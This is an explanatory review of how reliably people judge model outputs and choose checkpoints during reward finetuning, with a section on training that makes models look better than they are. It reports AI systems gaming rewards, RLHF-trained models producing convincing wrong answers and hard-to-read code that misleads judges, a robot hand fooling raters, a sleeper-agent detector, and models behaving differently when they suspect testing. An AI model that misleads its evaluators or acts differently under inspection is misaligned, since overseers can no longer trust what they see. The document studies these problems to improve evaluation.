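Large changes take far fewer images to find. If a collapse like the one into over-saturated colours under HPSv2 affects nine images in ten, at least one of two images from a checkpoint will show it 99% of the time. The inspector also doesn't need to look at all 20 checkpoints. They can start in the middle, move to a later checkpoint if the images look fine or an earlier one if they don't, and keep halving the range until they find the last good one, which takes at most five checkpoints. With four images from each, that makes 20 images and about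 a minute of looking. This assumes that the images don't recover later in the run, and that one look is enough to tell good from bad.

This makes the rough practice of image researchers more defensible than the comparison table suggests. Very few samples are needed to spot an obvious collapse, and someone who can't tell two checkpoints apart after 100 comparisons probably won't lose much average quality by choosing the wrong one. Neither point helps with rare faults, which can do serious harm while hardly changing the average.

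### People miss what they rarely see

The arithmetic so far is for an inspector who notices the fault in every faulty output they look at. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how well people notice rare things by having them search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

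Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the result and offered an explanation. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 blurred grey objects. Ten could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in 50 did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

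Inspectors can usually scroll back, which would help if haste caused the misses, but haste doesn't seem to explain all of them. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes slipping 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of a breast-screening service, one or two a week. The readers missed 30% of the cancers during this normal work and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Fleck and Mitroff had expected radiologists to escape this effect because they usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest another cause in the title of their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

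The largest synthesis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports the effect. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to say they saw one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The reluctance was greater in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, probably because they kept hearing that "absent" was correct. A developer reading samples gets no such feedback, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so some weak results may have gone unpublished.

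Adding inspectors doesn't always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of blood cells. The students knew what share of the cells was cancerous but got no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and taking the majority view of several students raised the miss rate. If each person has a 60% chance of missing a fault, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time. A team looking for rare faults should therefore investigate when even one person objects, although this will also produce more false alarms.

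### From baggage scans to chatbots

Most of these experiments had people search pictures for a known target, which is only partly like reading a chatbot's answers. Sawyer and Hancock came closer by having people process 300 emails, some of them malicious. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. But the security company Kaspersky notes that the experiment had only 33 participants, all students. At a rate of 1%, each would have seen just three attacks.

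A model inspector also has an easier job than a baggage screener in one way, because the screener has to catch every gun, while the inspector needs to notice a recurring fault only once. If a fault occurs in 1% of outputs and the inspector misses 30% of those cases, the inspector would notice it in 0.7% of outputs on average. The sample needed for a 95% chance of noticing it at least once rises from 299 outputs to 427, which is still manageable.

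That calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the others. This works for a reader whose attention wanders, but not for one who doesn't know what the fault looks like. The people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment knew they were looking for a tool. Someone who doesn't recognize a subtle bug or wrong Tamil as a fault will still miss it after reading 427 outputs.

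## How accurate are people as judges of model output?

People usually notice when an output is badly broken, and they can usually say which of two very different outputs is better. They are much less reliable at judging whether a fluent answer is correct, especially when it sounds confident. For example, a reader may prefer the clearer of two medical answers without noticing that it gives the wrong dose.

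### Noticing that something is wrong

People easily notice gross mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked paid online crowdworkers to check language models' news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. To test whether the workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them the model's response to a different prompt. The workers rated it lower than the response beside it more than 97% of the time.

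They were worse at saying what was wrong with these misplaced responses, marking them as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which influences their answers to specific questions. If so, an inspector's sense that an output is bad deserves more trust than their explanation. The testers who found the GPT-4o update slightly off may be an example.

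Workers also agreed with each other more about some errors than others. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), they scored 0.94 on whether a response refused a reasonable request, which anyone can see, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes work to check.

Untrained readers may not notice anything unusual about a text that has no obvious flaw. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a model. Each worker read five texts. Workers who saw texts by people and by GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, a newer model, workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. They still chose "definitely" for about half of their answers, and they agreed with each other barely more than they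 would have by chance.

The workers' explanations suggest they were looking at the wrong things. In a sample of 150, nearly twice as many comments were about form, such as spelling and style, as about what the text meant. Some workers treated grammatical mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others as a sign of a machine.

The researchers then gave new groups of workers brief training. Three practice texts with the answers explained worked best, raising accuracy to 55%. Half of the sampled comments were now about content, up from a quarter, but accuracy didn't improve significantly for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Workers who read for meaning evidently still needed to know what to look for.

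These results are mainly of historical interest, because today's models write far better than GPT-3. Identifying machine-written text also differs from inspecting it for faults, since a machine-written text can be good. But readers who rely on grammar and style will find even fewer clues in the output of newer models, where faults are more likely to be in the content.

### Ranking images

People did much better in studies that asked them to compare images from reward-finetuned models. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared images from the original FLUX.1-dev image generator and three checkpoints finetuned to put legible text in pictures, two with Flow-GRPO and one with the paper's own method, GDRO. The reward came from an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which reads the text in an image and checks it against the prompt. In each of 20 sets of four images, 21 people picked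 a winner for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality. They could also declare a tie between the finetuned models.

| Model | OCR score | Text accuracy votes | Prompt match votes | Quality votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, lower score | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, higher score | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
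| Tie | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The checkpoint with the highest reward received the fewest votes for quality and for matching the prompt. As the Flow-GRPO score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, the share of quality votes fell by more than half. The two Flow-GRPO checkpoints may have split the votes of people who liked that style, but their combined share of the quality votes was still only 26%, compared with 67% for the original model and GDRO combined.

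People mostly saw no difference between the finetuned models in text accuracy, which the reward was supposed to measure. The OCR program had trouble with slanted lettering that people could read easily. For example, one GDRO picture with correct but slanted text scored only 0.50. Flow-GRPO raised its score by making the text larger and straighter, until the text crowded out the rest of the picture. Someone choosing between the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints by eye would probably have taken the earlier one, even though the later one scored higher.

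The result is fairly strong for such a small study. Its main weakness is that all 420 votes on each question came from 20 sets of images, so a few unusual prompts could have shifted the percentages. The totals also don't show whether the 21 people agreed about any particular picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues don't say who these people were or how the team recruited them.

*Step Back to Move Forward* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, RA-GRPO, with a rival, DanceGRPO, on 360 samples. People preferred RA-GRPO 73.12% of the time for matching the prompt, 69.35% for image quality and 67.91% for aesthetics. The paper also shows individual DanceGRPO images that scored slightly higher than RA-GRPO's more natural ones, despite having unnatural highlights or muddy, dark tones.

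But RA-GRPO also had the higher average reward, 0.378 against 0.359 for DanceGRPO, when both methods trained on HPSv2.1, a newer version of the HPSv2 preference score. The study is good evidence that people preferred RA-GRPO, but because the preferred method also scored higher, it doesn't show people rejecting a model because they recognized that its score was inflated.

Wu and colleagues don't say who the judges were or how many took part. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 360, so each sample may have received several votes, or the researchers may have left out some comparisons.

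### When researchers judge their own method

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) are more open about who did the judging. They finetuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in images and compared their method with several others on 30 prompts. One of the paper's authors made every comparison alone. That author generally preferred their own method's images for visual quality and found its text about as accurate as that of the other methods.

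This is much weaker evidence than a panel of outsiders would provide. An author wants the method to succeed and has probably seen enough of its images to recognize them. Han and colleagues don't describe hiding which method made each image, and hiding the labels might not have been enough if one method tends to produce oversized text. A single judge's personal taste also can't be separated from a preference that most people would share. And 30 comparisons are very few. Even with no ties, a method would have to win at least 21 to rule out an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

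Authors' one advantage as judges is that they know what to look for. Someone who has spent months studying reward hacking may spot a distorted background that a casual viewer would miss. Their judgments are therefore useful for deciding what to fix, and are most convincing when they go against the author's own method. Ziegler and colleagues' unease about publishing their own ratings is consistent with this.

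All three image studies come from researchers presenting a new method, who have less reason to publish a comparison their method loses. The rival methods' images also had fairly obvious faults, such as giant lettering. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether people can rank neighbouring checkpoints from a single run.

### Ranking text for different users

People can also agree closely about text when the comparison is easy. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students compared models' answers to programming problems from the point of view of either a beginner or an advanced developer. On the standard benchmark prompts, the students agreed 94% of the time. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

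The researchers had chosen shorter answers on which at least two language-model judges agreed, so these comparisons were easier than average. Each student still needed about an hour for 12 of them. Agreement was lower on eight comparisons with user-tailored prompts and longer answers, but eight comparisons are too few to estimate how much lower.

The main experiment suggests that the better answer often depends on who is asking. Itzhak and colleagues described four imaginary users, rewrote the programming problems as each might phrase them, and had language models judge the answers on each user's behalf. They compared GPT-5.1 with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the original prompts, 6% with neutrally reworded prompts, and 77% with prompts in the beginner's own style. For an advanced developer, tailoring the prompts lowered GPT-5.1's win rate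 from 91% to 58%.

The researchers think this is because GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution unless the prompt asks for more, while GPT-OSS-20B explains things like a tutor. A beginner would prefer GPT-OSS-20B's answer if both models saw only the problem. Once the prompt mentioned that the user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 could explain things too.

Language models did the judging, and the check against people was inconclusive for the tailored prompts, so real beginners might not show as large a reversal. Even if the reversal is smaller, an experienced programmer who reasonably prefers the shorter answer may still pick the wrong checkpoint for a product aimed at students. To rank outputs accurately, an inspector has to predict what the intended users would prefer when they write their own prompts.

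### Judging whether an answer is correct

A factual claim is right or wrong whoever reads it, so it makes more sense here to speak of a judge's error rate. Hosking and colleagues measured how much a confident tone affects that rate. They gave models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked the responses that contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves, excluding refusals, to estimate the true rate of such errors.

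| Instruction to the model | Responses crowdworkers marked as having a factual error | Responses the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive responses, compared with 57% in cautious ones.

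An inspector who misses most errors would have to read many more outputs. For a 95% chance of noticing an error that occurs in 1% of outputs, an inspector who catches only 9% of such errors needs to read at least 3,300 outputs, compared with 299 for one who catches them all.

The researchers' own error rates are less certain than they look in the table. They checked 300 responses across five styles, about 60 per style, so their figures for cautious and assertive responses rest on fewer than 20 errors each. They also knew what they were testing and accept that their labels may not be completely unbiased. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which gave the models fewer chances to make a false claim. But none of this explains why the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive responses. The gap between their error rate and the researchers' was 22 percentage points, far larger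 than the differences between the researchers' own rates.

Haste may explain part of it. Workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 for checking two responses, and their median earnings were more than £13 an hour. So a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both responses for every kind of error. A developer who looks up every claim should do better, but someone skimming 50 samples may not.

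Asking people which response they prefer doesn't solve the problem. A separate group of workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing to answer lowered these ratings the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Quality ratings also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. This doesn't prove that a confident tone makes people like a response, since good responses may simply sound more confident. But a model trained on such ratings could learn to sound confident without giving better answers. Later experiments found that people made more mistakes in judging a model's answers after the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

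The models in this study date from 2023, and newer ones probably make fewer factual errors on simple prompts like these. People wouldn't necessarily catch the remaining errors more reliably, because a confident tone would presumably still discourage checking, and people tend to miss rare things more often than common ones.

### How people vibe-test

Many people who use language models judge them informally, or "vibe-test" them. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all AI experts or other technical people, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. They most often tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. The researchers found similar habits in 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They concluded that vibe-testers adapt both their prompts and their standards for judging, so two people can test the same models and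 reach different verdicts.

When asked how they judged answers, 92% of respondents mentioned correctness, 59% mentioned clarity and 41% mentioned how well the answer suited their way of working. Correctness is the hardest of these to judge by reading.

In the same survey, 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Such disagreement is common, but the survey doesn't show whether the users or the benchmarks were right. A model may have been tuned to do well on a benchmark, or a user may have tried it on a few unrepresentative tasks.

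In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Most used other companies' models rather than training their own, so they weren't choosing between checkpoints. Twelve began with vibe checks, which one called "irreplaceable", but only three could explain fairly clearly what they did. Others spoke of a gut feeling.

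Some people had made the process more systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for many characters, asked whether each line would sound like that character if spoken aloud, and entered marks out of ten in a huge spreadsheet, but still described the result as "based on vibes". A data scientist who worked on tools for the police first prompted the model informally to learn what to look for, then generated a larger, structured set of responses for users to rate.

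van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help people make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. The interviews support the first half of this, since people found standard benchmarks nearly useless for their particular products. But the interviews don't show how often vibe checks were right. In an older survey that the researchers cite, 71% of people working on text generation trusted manual inspection more than automatic measures, and trust isn't accuracy either.

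The interviews also show how experts and ordinary users can disagree. One interviewee, who worked on voice assistants for cars, had watched people think aloud while using the system. Sometimes the model did something only loosely related to the request, which delighted the user but looked like a bug to the technical staff. Users also approved of the GPT-4o update, but some experts were uneasy about it for good reason.

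Which group to trust depends on what is being judged. Users know best whether they enjoyed an answer, but they may not know whether it was true. An interviewee working on legal research found thumbs-up/down ratings of little use because legal answers can go wrong in very specific ways that the ratings don't identify. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees consulted subject experts, such as lawyers who checked legal accuracy.

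### When standards change along the way

Judges may also change their minds about what counts as a good output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. The developers graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Many revised their standards as they read, a pattern Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

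Five of the nine developers wanted to add new criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two developers began with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another noticed that some outputs said "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all, commenting, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

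Human judgments of model output can be inconsistent because an inspector's standard may change between checkpoints. Suppose two checkpoints each produce 100 outputs, of which 60 contain only proper nouns, 25 contain mostly proper nouns and 15 contain few. An inspector who requires only proper nouns passes 60 outputs from the first checkpoint. If the inspector then starts accepting outputs with mostly proper nouns, 85 pass from the second. The second checkpoint seems far better, although the two are equally good.

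The developers often adjusted their criteria to fit what the model was doing, which is a particular concern for checkpoint selection. If someone looking through checkpoints in order does the same while the images slowly darken, their idea of normal brightness may shift too, and the pictures may never look wrong to them. The study didn't test this, since everyone graded one model's outputs for at most 40 minutes, but the possibility is another reason to compare each checkpoint with the original model.

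Sticking rigidly to the first standard keeps grades comparable, but the grades can stop reflecting what the grader thinks. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad.

Criteria drift is also how people discover faults nobody anticipated. Two developers graded some outputs before writing any criteria, and one of them found rules that couldn't have come from reading the prompt. Another developer, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

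The researchers doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because the criteria depend partly on the outputs, and a new model produces new outputs. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover students' common mistakes, and to courts refining their standards as new cases arrive. The study was too small to confirm this, with nine people and one short session each, but a developer who switches to a new checkpoint should expect to reconsider some criteria.

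Several of the developers regraded earlier outputs after changing their criteria, and were glad that the tool let them. Regrading lets inspectors use what they have learned and still compare the outputs fairly. It is easy with 20 outputs, but if someone changes their criteria near the end of 2,000 long answers, regrading them could take another five weeks.

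## Can training produce a model that looks better than it is?

Training can make a model look better without making it better, especially when the reward comes from people who can't see everything they need to judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but only moved in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

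*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. A flat video gives few clues about depth, so a robot's hand in front of an object can look like it is wrapped around the object. If people prefer such clips, the reward model learns to score them highly, and training makes the robot put its hand there more often, even if it knows nothing about cameras or people.

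Anyone looking at the picture of turtles with "sixx" written above them could see the mistake the scorer missed, but the robot hand fooled people. Someone comparing checkpoints from the same camera angle would probably have made the same mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Training that rewards a model for producing what looks good to people, instead of what is good, can make the model look better than it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, calls this "deceptive inflation". Despite the name, it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

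### An experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is reward finetuning with a reward based on people's judgments. The researchers asked people to judge a model's answers before and after this training, and compared the verdicts with the correct answers. They used two tasks:

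- In QuALITY, a reading test, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers. It has to choose one and argue for it.
- In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model has to write a program in Python. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

They started with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and first trained them to imitate good answers. For reading, they then tried two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in the same kind of test, and the general reward model was trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena.

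The researchers didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

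Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and the programmers could run the code on their own tests. The judges saw both versions' answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version had written them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

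| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 for programming. Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from comparing different questions.

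After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Their approval had also gone up, so someone comparing the two checkpoints by eye would have mistaken this for progress and wrongly kept the trained one.

The judges don't seem to have become careless. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten judges and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

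A higher false positive rate also means that reviewers have to read more outputs to notice an error. If an error occurs in 1% of outputs, a reviewer with a 41% false positive rate needs to read about 510 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing it. At 65%, the reviewer needs to read about 860.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model's mistakes were often easy to spot because it invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more persuasive. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up statistics that led a judge to write "Agree!" The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, kept its arguments consistent, and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

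The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Judges who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its clear structure let judges find the error easily. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

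These habits resemble what the programming reward favoured, since it checked only two easy tests and ignored readability. To find out whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem, Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

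### Objections to the experiment

The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a 5,000-token passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. With more time they would presumably catch more errors, so the percentages aren't fixed properties of human judgment. But the time limit was the same before and after training, so it doesn't explain why the judges got worse. Developers who skim samples may also spend less than three minutes on each one.

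The models were also small and are now old. A more capable model would get more of these questions right, leaving fewer wrong answers to defend, but it might also defend those better. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

A more serious objection comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task, they noticed that the trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. They went through the code and found two problems:

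1. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that the shortened story was too short to settle the answer in 88.6% of the training examples.
2. The reward model never saw the story at all. It could tell whether an argument sounded convincing, but it had no way to check the argument against the text.

Under these conditions, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could raise the reward mainly by making arguments more persuasive.

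Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they removed the full stories and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original setup. So the choice of model or the prompts must have mattered as well as the missing text.

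This is strong evidence that the original reading result depended on an unusual setup, but it covers only one of the three experiments, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They found milder problems in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and that limit may have encouraged dense code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the programming result.

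Chandna and colleagues include a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long article. They add that common training tools often cut off long inputs. The first point is reasonable, because a busy rater may well skip the article. The second is weaker, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide most of the text from the model. The original paper mentioned neither limitation and described its training as standard.

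The dispute is mostly about how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The judges did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever caused the models to write them. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o is one likely example.

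Inspection is also supposed to catch bugs. The sign error in 2019 produced obviously bad text, but this training setup produced answers that people liked better, so the run would have looked successful to anyone reading them one at a time. Chandna and colleagues found the problem by looking at many answers together, where the repeated letter was obvious.

### Misleading without meaning to

None of this shows that the models were lying. For most of the reading questions, the model hadn't seen enough of the story to work out the right answer, so it could hardly have been hiding that answer. Training had made certain kinds of argument more likely because they scored well, just as it had with the robot's hand movement.

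A tool that finds deliberately planted bad behaviour may miss errors that training has made convincing by accident. Researchers had earlier trained a "sleeper agent", a model that deliberately wrote flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. A detector based on the model's internal activity could separate its flawed programs from its sound ones with a score of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, and it did no better than guessing.

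Recent models also often suspect that someone is testing them, so they may behave differently during an inspection than in ordinary use. An inspector could then judge every sample correctly and still get the wrong impression of the model.

### Showing people the version they like best

Developers can also make a model look better by trying several versions on people and publishing only the best result. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417. According to the launch post, which Willison quotes, the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

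LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. When LMArena tested the public version, several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AiNews reports.

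heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different versions used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The voters may have judged the experimental version fairly by their own tastes, but their votes didn't apply to the model that most developers received.

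Meta had also tested many more versions than it announced. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on the main Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Companies could compare the scores of their private versions, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and also submits models to the Arena.

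To measure how much this can help, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Luck could easily explain the first gap. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are 95% margins, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Luck would produce a gap as large as the second only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one of the larger candidates.

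The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the paper gives conflicting results. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

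An 11-point Elo lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. LMArena's figure is plausible if luck is the only problem. A score based on 3,000 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good models would be about 14 points too high on average.

New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because of voters' tastes. If a version wins because it writes longer answers with more emoticons, new voters with the same tastes will prefer it too, and its score will stay high however many votes it gets. This is a problem if the longer answers are no more useful.

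LMArena says any developer may test several versions, and finding the best one is a legitimate use of the site. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. LMArena's first response disappointed Willison because it didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the highest score. The provisional label doesn't remove that incentive either, though it makes a lucky score less valuable.

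### How much pressure does choosing a checkpoint add?

A developer who picks the best-looking checkpoint is also optimizing for human approval, but much more weakly than one who includes approval in the reward. One way to compare the two is to count bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of k checkpoints conveys at most log₂ k bits, so choosing one of 20 conveys at most about 4.3 bits.

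Reward finetuning can use far more information from human judgments than choosing a checkpoint does. OpenAI needed about 900 bits of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The 38,716 preferences behind the general reward in the reading experiment contain up to one bit each, so together they contain up to about 9,000 times as much information as a choice among 20 checkpoints. The reward model trained on these preferences then scores every new answer the finetuned model writes during training.

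Choosing among checkpoints can't create a misleading habit that none of them has. If each of 20 checkpoints has a one in 1,000 chance of having such a habit, the chance that at least one has it is at most 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Even an inspector who always picked the most misleading checkpoint could not raise the risk above that. In general, choosing among k checkpoints can make such a habit at most k times as likely as it is in a single checkpoint.

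The inspector will also select partly for real quality. Suppose quality and superficial appeal vary independently and by the same amount across the 20 checkpoints, and the inspector responds equally to both. The checkpoint that looks best will on average be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.3 in appeal. It is a good choice, but half of its apparent advantage is superficial. If the run has gone past its peak, appeal may be rising while quality falls, and the best-looking checkpoint could then be worse than average.

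The pressure adds up when developers choose repeatedly. Ten choices among 20 checkpoints, each starting from the previous winner, convey up to 43 bits of information. In the worst case, each choice could make a misleading habit 20 times as likely, but only if every round produced new variations and the next model inherited the result. Checkpoints from one run are usually too similar for that. But developers make many other choices that steer the model towards what looks good to them, such as changing the reward weights, the KL penalty or the training data after looking at samples. If the next model learns from the chosen model's answers, habits the inspector missed can spread, as the goblins did at OpenAI.

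The number of bits measures only what the inspector's choice adds, but the reward may already have made the checkpoints misleading. Choosing between the trained and untrained models in the reading experiment would have taken only one bit, and most inspectors would probably have chosen the model whose wrong answers were harder to spot.

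## Can an automatic measure say when to stop?

Developers cannot yet rely on any automatic measure to decide when to stop finetuning. Several measures can detect that a run has gone wrong, often with much less effort than human inspection. But each misses some faults, and a measure that resembles the reward tends to miss the faults that the reward encourages.

A stopping rule needs a number that changes when outputs get worse and a threshold for how much change should end the run. If the threshold is so low that the rule reacts to every dip, training will end while the model is still improving. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a drawback of early stopping.

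### Signals from the training run

The easiest measures to obtain are those that training already produces, such as the KL divergence from the starting model. A developer could stop at a fixed KL, but in Gao and colleagues' curves the peak comes at a different KL for each reward model, so a limit that suits one run may be too late for another.

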